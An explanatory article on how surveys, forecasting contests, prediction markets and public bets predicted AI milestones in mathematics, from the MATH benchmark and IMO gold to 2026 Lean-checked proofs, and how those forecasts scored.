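# Forecasting when AI will master hard mathematics: expert surveys, prize tournaments and their accuracy

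## What is forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of mathematical performance, or of how likely they are to reach it by a given date. AI researchers have given such estimates in surveys since 2016. Trained forecasters, traders and members of the public have also made them in tournaments, markets and a few signed bets. Mathematics suits forecasting better than most subjects because graders can usually determine whether an answer or a proof is correct. The levels range from school competition problems to questions that had been open for more than a century. AI had reached most of these levels by the end of 2026, so the forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

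A milestone is a stated level of AI performance in mathematics whose date or probability someone forecasts. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for determining whether and when the forecasting question is settled, and with what answer.

### The milestones

The easiest of the common milestones comes from a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) named MATH. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American school competitions, with 5,000 kept for testing. Every problem has a single final answer, such as a fraction or a short expression. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same and ignoring the reasoning. For a rough human comparison, six university students each had an hour to work on 20 of the problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics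 got 8 right, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 18. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also made a conditional forecast. If accuracy kept rising with model size as it had so far, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to reach even 40%. They concluded that real progress would take new methods. Fifteen months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported 50.3% from Minerva, a Google model with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. Size alone still helped little, since Minerva started from a general-purpose model of the same size that scored 8.8%. Further training on mathematical web pages and papers raised the score to 33.6%, and sampling 64 solutions to each problem and keeping the most common answer raised it to 50.3%.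 So whether AI had passed 50% in June 2022 depends on whether the resolution criteria allow a vote among many attempts.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that requires proofs. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them. Human graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point, according to a preview of the 2025 contest by the research group Epoch AI. Gold medals go to roughly the top 8% of contestants, so the score needed for gold depends on how others do. In the ten years before 2025, full marks on four problems were enough for gold three times, and full marks on five were needed the other seven times.

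An AI system first reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model scored 35 points by solving five problems in full. The IMO's own coordinators graded those proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, but three former medallists graded that model's proofs. The coordinators' approval covers only the written solutions. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate how much computing power the models used or whether humans had helped, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

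A medal is also a rather noisy measure of ability, since it depends on which six problems the organisers pick. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) illustrates this with difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they missed was rated 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000. Almost any system of moderate Olympiad ability would have solved the same five.

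FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own benchmark, again uses questions with checkable answers, but far harder ones. The problems are unpublished, which lowers the chance that a model has trained on the solutions, and are divided into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes them as expert-level. A model can score well without writing a proof that a referee would accept, so in that respect the benchmark is less demanding than the IMO. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026).

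Publishable research means a result that is new, correct and interesting enough for a journal. There is no answer key, and the usual check is peer review, which takes months and requires judgement. Some research problems can be checked quickly because they ask for a better construction or a tighter bound. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues ran the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 such problems. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area could have found any one of these results within months. Epoch AI found that by August 2026 a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. AI-made research became ordinary at some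 point between those two reports, but it would be hard to name the month.

One way around this difficulty is to fix a list of open problems in advance. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 significant questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were open in August. Each question is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An AI system must prove or disprove the statements within a fixed budget, and no referee has to decide whether the work is interesting.

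The hardest targets are the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. One is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can start out smooth and develop infinite speeds in a finite time. The official text lists four statements. A and B are that flows stay smooth, and C and D are that they can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

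The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the non-trivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. It matters because those zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, so referees could not realistically have checked it in the ordinary way.

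*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the checks that took its place. Volunteers confirmed that Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, correctly states the hypothesis, and that Alpöge's code compiles without errors. They used two independent tools to compare the theorem in his code with Mathlib's statement, then ran the exported proof through several checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages. All this took about a day. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein repeated the exercise on his university's servers. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, separately written checker also found no errors. As Torres points out, none of this explains the proof, but forecast questions rarely ask for an explanation,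 and a Lean certificate is about the strongest evidence available for resolving such questions.

| Milestone | Reached | What checked it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH above 50% | June 2022 | Program compares final answers | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| IMO gold-medal score | July 2025 | IMO coordinators grade written proofs | Luong and Lockhart |
| FrontierMath above 90% | September 2026 | Comparison with known answers | Todd |
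| Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | Lean | OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | Lean, with several independent checkers | Lean and Mathlib communities |

These are the dates when results were publicly reported. OpenAI's agents had their proof on 5 September and the company published it on 8 September, a gap that could matter for bets on a particular week.

### Four ways to collect forecasts

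Survey respondents usually give a number and little else. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has put questions about mathematics to published AI researchers several times since 2016, in what is now the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents can answer quickly, need not defend their answers, and face no penalty if they turn out wrong ten years later. Because answering takes so little effort, a survey can reach thousands of specialists who would never complete anything longer.

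Scored tournaments require more work from participants, who forecast a fixed list of questions, often give written reasons, and may revise their numbers after reading other people's. When the questions resolve, the organisers compute scores and sometimes pay the best performers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics).

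Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as one dollar, if an event happens. If a contract's price is 30 cents, a trader who believes the event has a 40% chance expects an average profit of 10 cents per contract, and buying by such traders pushes the price up. The price can therefore be read as a probability, even though no trader has to state one. This reading requires some caution, because money in a contract that resolves in 2030 earns nothing elsewhere in the meantime, and a market with few traders may stay at an unreasonable price for months.

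A public bet needs only two people who disagree and can agree on terms. Suppose one stakes $300 against the other's $100 that AI will not solve some problem by 2030. The first breaks even on average if the chance of a solution is 25%, so the bet suggests only that the first person puts the chance below 25% and the second puts it above. Both also risk their reputations, which respondents to an anonymous survey do not.

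Two kinds of prize are relevant here. A forecasting prize pays people for accurate predictions, so a forecaster who gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 3% chance by some date benefits if no proof appears by then. A solution prize pays for the mathematics itself. Examples are the Clay Institute's million dollars and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, which is for AI models that solve Olympiad-style problems. Whether someone will solve a problem is also a separate question from whether someone will collect the prize for it. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes money, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, thought it unclear whether any human was eligible. He put the company's computing bill at $15 million or more, many times the value of the prize.

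### Probabilities, dates and quantiles

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a 20% chance that an AI system wins IMO gold by the end of 2025. In a date forecast, the forecaster is given a probability and supplies the year. Someone who answers "2032" when asked when the chance will reach 50% has given a median, meaning they think the event is as likely to happen before 2032 as after it.

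A single date doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so careful surveys collect several quantiles, the dates by which the forecaster's probability reaches set levels. For example, a forecaster might give 10% by 2026, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2050. The span from 2026 to 2050 is that forecaster's 80% credible interval, the period to which they give an 80% chance of containing the true date. If the event happens in 2025, it falls outside the interval, in the earliest 10% of the forecaster's probability. Some forecasters think an event may never happen, and someone who puts 30% on "never" has no 90% date.

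Scores in both formats depend on the resolution criteria, as Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 IMO shows. Epoch AI gave AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built for formal proofs, a 70% chance of gold if DeepMind released a result for it. It gave a 60% chance that at least one large language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually the hardest. DeepMind reported a score for Gemini but none for AlphaProof, so the 70% forecast could not be scored. The 60% event happened. The 5% event also happened, but only because problem 3 was unusually easy that year. Epoch AI later reviewed the models' proofs and saw no ability that earlier systems had lacked. The 5% forecast therefore scores badly, even though the belief behind it largely held up.

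### Brier and logarithmic scores

Once an event has happened or failed to happen, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Some organisers add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these figures. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

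Suppose that one forecaster gave an event 2%, another gave it 9%, and it happened.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | (0.02 − 1)² = 0.960 | −ln 0.02 = 3.91 |
| 9% | (0.09 − 1)² = 0.828 | −ln 0.09 = 2.41 |
| 50%, for comparison | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Both forecasters did badly under the Brier score, and the gap between them looks modest. The logarithmic score separates them more because it depends on the ratio of their probabilities, and the second forecaster gave the event four and a half times as much probability as the first. The two rules differ most when a forecaster gives 0% to something that happens, which scores 1 under the Brier rule and infinity under the logarithmic one. Had the event not happened, the 2% forecaster would have had the better Brier score, 0.0004 against 0.0081.

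Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, a person who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero only when *p* = *q*. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, is not a proper scoring rule. Under that rule, someone who believed 9% would get the best expected score by reporting 0%, so the organisers would not learn the forecaster's actual estimate.

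A simple way to score a date forecast is to measure how far its median is from the true date. A median of 2032 for an event that happened in 2025 is off by seven years. This works only once the event has occurred, so the milestones reached earliest are scored first. A tally that leaves out pending milestones will therefore overstate forecasters' tendency to predict dates that are too late.

### What one event can tell

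A forecaster who gave a 2% chance to an event that then happened was not necessarily wrong, because events with a true chance of 2% happen one time in fifty. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. For example, about 2% of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 2% chance should happen. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, because a single outcome is either 0 or 1 and can't match a probability in between.

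The single event can still be used to compare the two forecasters. The second gave it four and a half times the probability that the first did, so it should shift an observer's trust toward the second by that factor and no more. Judging calibration takes many questions. If the first forecaster had given 2% to each of fifty unrelated events and was well calibrated, about one should have happened, and the chance of four or more would be under 2%, so four would be good grounds for suspicion. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful, since someone who says 50% for every event in a group, half of which occur, is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which ones will occur.

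The milestones in mathematics are not unrelated, because the same general advance in AI drove the scores on MATH, the Olympiad medals and the proofs of 2026. A forecaster who misjudged the overall pace would have missed all of them, while a good or lucky guess about the pace would have made all five forecasts look skilled. Five milestones reached early are therefore much weaker evidence about anyone's judgement than five independent surprises would be.

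## What have surveys of AI researchers predicted about mathematics?

The longest record of what AI researchers expect comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The organisers changed few questions between the first three rounds, so the results show how opinion moved. Only two tasks in 2016 and three in 2023 were about mathematics. In December 2024, the researchers' central estimate for the hardest one, solving a famous open problem, was about 2054, but OpenAI's agents solved such a problem 21 months after that survey.

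### Who answered

The invitations go to people who have recently published in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, in which 1,634 researchers were invited and 352 (about 21%) replied. All had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two of the field's main meetings. The 2022 round went to a random half of those who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, and 738 replied. The December 2024 round drew 1,580 replies, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*).

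The 2023 round was the largest. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues expanded the survey to authors from five conferences and a journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 authors and received 2,778 replies, 15% of the addresses that worked. To test whether payment would increase the response rate, they offered it to 1,003 randomly chosen authors but not to another 1,003 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Those offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers then offered everyone $50.

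A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size, but it can mislead if the people who didn't respond think differently. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online summary of the results, suspected that researchers with little concern about AI's risks had never opened the survey. The organisers had tried to prevent such self-selection by describing the subject only vaguely in the invitation. They also looked for signs of it in 2016, by collecting public information on 399 authors who had not replied. These people had been in the field longer than the respondents, 11.1 years against 8.6 on average, and had about two-thirds more citations. Grace and colleagues call the differences small, though the gap in citations seems larger than that. However, neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected AI to outperform humans at every task.

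In 2023 the organisers found larger gaps in who replied. People working in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average author contacted, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The shortage of industry researchers could matter more for mathematics than for most subjects, because companies built the systems that reached the milestones of 2025 and 2026. The organisers compared these traits with respondents' views on human-level AI but not with their answers about mathematics, so they can't rule out bias in those answers.

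Any bias in who responded probably didn't make the mathematical forecasts too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who are unconcerned about AI may also have been less likely to respond, and they may tend to expect slower progress. In either case, the majority who didn't respond would have given even later dates.

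### Three questions and their median dates

All the task questions are about feasibility. Under the 2023 definition, a task is feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not any laboratory tries. The mathematical tasks are these:

- **Putnam competition:** do as well as the best human entrants in this yearly contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada.
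- **Journal theorems:** routinely and autonomously prove theorems that today's top mathematics journals would publish, and come up with the theorems too.
- **Unsolved problem:** take a list of long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and solve one without more human input.

The organisers added the unsolved-problem task in 2023. For each task, respondents gave three dates, each paired with a probability. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The medians below are the dates when the average curve reaches 50%, so they are not quite the middle respondent's answers.

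| Task | Survey | Years until 50% chance | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 2016 | 34 | 2050 |
| Putnam competition | 2023 | 10 or fewer | 2033 or earlier |
| Journal theorems | 2016 | 43 | 2059 |
| Journal theorems | 2023 | 22 | 2045 |
| Unsolved problem | 2023 | 27 | 2050 |
| Unsolved problem | December 2024 | about 29 | about 2054 |

The 2016 figures come from only 45 people for the Putnam and 31 for journal theorems. In 2023 each task received around 250 estimates. The Putnam is not on the 2023 list of tasks that respondents placed more than ten years away, so its predicted date was at most ten years away. Between 2016 and 2023, the predicted date moved earlier by at least 17 years for the Putnam and by 14 years for journal theorems.

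Most of the change for journal theorems probably happened before 2022. Grace and colleagues charted the 2022 medians without printing the figures, but they tested whether answers changed between 2022 and 2023 by comparing averages that leave out the most extreme responses. The average for journal theorems moved by about a month. The Putnam average moved about three years earlier, which could be chance. The test isn't very precise, since a shift of seven years in either direction for journal theorems would also fit the data. Still, respondents changed their minds much more clearly about AI in general than about AI in mathematics. The median date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two surveys, a period in which both ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

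Todd gives the December 2024 median date for solving an unsolved problem as about 2054, four years later than in 2023. That difference may mean little. Different people answered each time, and, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, turning their answers into a single curve takes several judgement calls. But another 14 months of progress in AI had evidently not persuaded researchers that the famous problems were close to being solved.

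A median of 2050 is compatible with respondents giving some chance to 2026. The published charts show a wide spread around each date but give no exact figures for the mathematical tasks. The question about AI outperforming humans at everything offers a rough guide, because the organisers published two points on its curve: 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. If the 2023 curve for an unsolved problem had a similar shape, the respondents as a group gave a little under 10% to a solution by September 2026. That would still make their forecast a serious miss.

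### How the dates compare with events

The unsolved-problem forecasts are the easiest to judge. The proof that a forced Navier–Stokes flow can break down settled a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, 24 years before the median forecast in the 2023 survey and about 28 years before the median in the 2024 survey. Both errors are slightly larger under the surveys' definition, which counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it in less than a year. OpenAI had the proof by September 2026, so on a literal reading the task was already feasible in October 2025, within about ten months of the December 2024 survey.

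The condition still open to dispute is "without more input from humans". The Riemann hypothesis is a doubtful case because a mathematician found the proof with Claude. Navier–Stokes fits the wording better because a group of AI agents did the work, though people can disagree about how much guidance before the start should count. The verdict doesn't depend on that proof, however, because the question requires only one problem from a long list, and according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

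The standard for the Putnam is the performance of the best human entrants. This is higher than an IMO gold medal, so the gold-medal scores of July 2025 don't show that AI had met it. By the autumn of 2026, AI was proving results that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it would be hard to argue that a leading laboratory could not match the best undergraduates within a year. The 2016 median of 2050 was therefore at least 24 years too late. The 2023 forecast was much closer, but because it is only known to be "2033 or earlier", we can't tell how much closer.

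A reasonable person could still doubt that AI has mastered the journal-theorem task. The task requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and both famous proofs answered questions that people had posed long before. Choosing a question that other mathematicians will care about is a different skill from answering one. It is also unclear whether "publishable" covers a proof as long as the one for the Riemann hypothesis, which may be correct and historic but too long for a journal to print. The results of 2026 were certainly important enough for top journals, and with hundreds of problems solved, "routinely" looks defensible.

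A strict judge could therefore consider this question unresolved at the end of 2026, while a lenient one would say the median forecast of 2045 was 19 years too late. The feasibility rule favours the lenient reading because it requires only that a laboratory could build such a system within a year. Nobody has publicly tested whether one could.

### The good score of the 2016 survey

Before these results, the 2016 survey had a fairly good reputation for accuracy. In early 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked its forecasts for individual tasks, from folding laundry to writing a pop song. The experts' median dates implied that AI would have done nine of the tasks by then, and the analyst judged that it had done ten. The experts' Brier score was 0.19. After readers disputed some verdicts, the analyst changed two, deciding that AI had not beaten the best players of the video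 game StarCraft and that it could explain its moves in games, which changed the score to 0.21.

The experts therefore did better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The analyst also tested moving all their dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5. Later dates would have scored 0.26 and earlier ones 0.29, which suggests that the experts weren't strongly biased towards early or late dates. Their margin over 0.25 is thin, though. Counting one more task as done, because of a chatbot released just after the cut-off, would have worsened their score to 0.24.

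The analyst also judged whether tasks had been done by looking for public demonstrations, while the survey had asked what a laboratory could do if it tried. By 2023, for example, a laboratory might easily have built an AI that beat people at the game Angry Birds, but none may have been interested in trying. Such tasks make AI progress look slower than it was, which could hide a tendency among the experts to predict dates that were too late.

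None of this tested the mathematical forecasts. In early 2023 AI could not match the best Putnam entrants or routinely produce theorems for top journals, so the median forecasts of 2050 and 2059 still looked sensible, though they would soon look decades too late. Grace and colleagues had expected the tasks forecast for the following decade to show how reliable individual experts were, but those 20 of the 32 tasks included neither of the mathematical ones. The score therefore rested on the nearer forecasts and gave almost no evidence about the mathematical ones.

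Another person who had been scoring the same tasks drew a harsher conclusion from the 2022 survey. Its respondents predicted that AI would take about five years to do several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months, and at least one that AI could already do when the results came out. The critic argued that if researchers were that badly informed in 2022, their success in 2016 was probably luck. The Rethink Priorities analyst largely accepted the point about 2022 but noted that some estimates had moved in the right direction. For example, the estimate for writing a hit song had fallen from about ten years to about five.

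The criticism is fair, but the survey's format makes respondents look somewhat worse than they were. The organisers kept every task from 2016 in the later questionnaires, whether or not they thought AI had already done it, and asked how many years it would take. The type of curve they fitted always gives a median above zero, so even a group that mostly thought a task was already done would appear to place it in the future. That could explain a median of a few months, but it can hardly explain one of five years.

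### Does publishing in machine learning qualify someone to judge?

Forecasting AI's progress in mathematics draws on at least some knowledge of how quickly AI systems are improving and of what it takes to prove a hard theorem. Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences should know something about the first. Grace and colleagues argue that familiarity with the technology and its past progress puts these researchers in a good position to make educated guesses, though they concede that respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Publishing at these conferences doesn't show that a respondent knows what proving a hard theorem takes, since someone can publish for years on image recognition or robotics without reading a research paper in mathematics.

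Assigning questions at random made the mismatch worse. In 2023 each respondent got four of the 39 tasks. Random assignment is a good way to measure a whole field's opinion, because it stops enthusiasts from picking their favourite subject. But it also means that the 2050 median for an unsolved problem came from roughly 250 people with no particular connection to mathematics, who spent about 16 minutes on the entire survey.

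AI researchers seem to have treated advanced mathematics as one of the last things AI would learn, rather than estimating its progress separately. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems publishable in journals only two years before it outperformed humans at everything. In 2023 the median date for AI outperforming humans at every task was 2047, three years before the median for solving a famous open problem. The two dates do not strictly contradict each other. Different respondents answered the two questions, and AI might surpass every mathematician and still need more than a year to solve a problem that humans had failed at for decades. But machines that did all mathematical research better and more cheaply than people should have a good chance of solving at least one problem from a list.

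In 2016, respondents' citations and seniority made no clear difference to their forecasts of when AI would outperform humans at every task, but the region where they had taken their first degree made a large one. The median was 30 years among those who had studied in Asia and 74 among those who had studied in North America. In 2023, respondents from Asia still gave dates 11 years earlier than everyone else. Technical knowledge should not vary that much by continent among researchers who publish at the same conferences. Small changes in how the organisers asked a question also changed the answers a lot, which would be unlikely if respondents held firm, well-informed views.

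The fair comparison would be with people who know both AI and mathematics, such as researchers who build theorem-proving systems, but it can't be made with ESPAI data. If one respondent in twenty worked in that area, a sample of 250 would include about a dozen of them, too few to show whether their predicted dates were more accurate.

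## How well did contests and markets foresee exam and Olympiad mathematics?

Contest entrants and market traders underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, even though they, unlike survey respondents, have money or reputation at stake and many have years of practice. In 2021 the entrants in one contest expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to reach 12.7% within a year, but it reached 50.3%. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning IMO gold by the end of 2025. Traders came closer on the medal, but the price in one popular market was only 45% a week before the first AI company announced a gold-medal score.

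### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose group had created MATH, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays experienced forecasters for accurate probabilities. Entrants had until the end of September to predict the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of classifying images altered to mislead the model. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four dates, with larger payments for the later ones.

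The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The crowd's central forecast was 12.7% for 2022 and 52% for 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, who wasn't sure even the top of his own range would have included 50%. He assumed the forecasters were right and wondered how they had reached that number. When his group first released MATH, at least one person had told them it was pointless because the problems were far beyond what models could do.

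Minerva's score of 50.3% became public on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts fell due. It was almost 38 points above the crowd's forecast, in a range to which the crowd had given almost no probability. Steinhardt noted that the first-year forecast would have looked much better if the result had come out a day later. Timing does not explain the error in the forecast for 2025. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The Hypermind crowd had forecast a range of about 40% to 60% for the middle of that year.

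The entrants' largest error was on mathematics, but they also underestimated progress on MMLU. The score there was 68% against a forecast of 57%, far in the tail of their forecast distribution. Video recognition did somewhat better than they expected, while progress on the altered images was slower than they had predicted.

### Did the interface make the forecasts too narrow?

Some entrants complained that Hypermind did not let them express how unsure they were. On certain questions, the interface capped the standard deviation, which measures how widely a forecast spreads around its centre. Entrants also could not combine several curves into one forecast, as they could on Metaculus. Suppose a forecaster thought MATH scores would probably rise to about 12%, but saw a one in ten chance that a new method would lift them to between 30% and 70%. Representing that belief takes a tall hump at 12%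 and a low, wide one further right. A forecaster limited to a single narrow hump would have to assign almost no probability to a score of 50%.

The cap on forecast width explains little of the miss on MATH, though the complaint about it is fair. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who published his entries, did not use the widest setting on that question. He would have liked to combine several curves, but thought there was a 90% chance that the actual result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile. The cap mattered more for MMLU, where he thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have put the result inside his 90% interval.

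Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Their software accepted a distribution of any shape, so they faced no such limits. They thought it roughly 75% likely that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

One reader made a decent argument, with hindsight, that the 2021 forecasts should have been wider. Researchers had tried very few models on MATH, so nobody knew how well a serious attempt would do. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. An entrant who had looked up a few such cases would have had reason to give a jump on MATH more than a very small probability.

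Steinhardt registered his own predictions for MATH and MMLU in July 2022, once Minerva's result was known. A year later, the MATH score fell at his 41st percentile, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU score fell at his 66th. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares these predictions with those of other groups and concludes that he and the Metaculus crowd did best. He calls both well calibrated, though two benchmarks in one year are weak evidence of that. He had, however, corrected his error of 2021. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the Hypermind forecasters again underestimated progress by the widest margin.

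### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another, and the tournament paid for both accuracy and persuasion. Most of the 172 questions concerned subjects other than mathematics or the distant future, but 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

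Four of those were about AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. QuALITY, in the third row, tests understanding of long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
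| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Hypermind entrants had only scores below 7% to go on. XPT participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, four months after Minerva's result, so they could have known that AI had gone from 6.9% to 50.3% on MATH in about a year. The XPT's superforecasters still gave less than a 10% chance to the score that models went on to reach.

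The experts did better on all four questions. On the Olympiad, they gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so their logarithmic score was 2.45 against 3.77 (lower is better). The tournament's other results make it less clear that knowledge of AI beat general forecasting skill. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, and there their optimism made them less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field would produce both results, since AI progressed quickly and carbon capture did not.

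The experts who took part were also an unusual group, a point readers and participants discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the first results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have expected faster AI progress than their colleagues did. The wider field did no better, judging by the AI Impacts surveys.

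The debate built into the tournament changed few minds. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the details in the meantime. The dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, identified only by username. Under those conditions, an AI specialist had little chance of convincing a sceptical superforecaster that Minerva's result mattered.

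### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had also competed in the 2008 IMO. In November 2021 he was arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about how suddenly AI would advance. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on the Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%".

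Christiano had started much lower, thinking at first that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking up old problems and the scores needed for medals, though no AI system had improved in the meantime. In a 2025 post, he called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He suspected that wanting to be consistent had then kept his final estimate too low.

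Christiano thought a conventional theorem-proving program might win gold in a year when the threshold happened to be low. It could do so by solving the kinds of Olympiad problem that are hard for students but almost mechanical for a computer, including much of geometry and inequalities in three variables. A reader who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a similar but harder contest, thought this more likely than Christiano did. He argued that a specialised program might have scored 35 points at the 2015 IMO by solving the five easiest problems, even if it could not solve the sixth.

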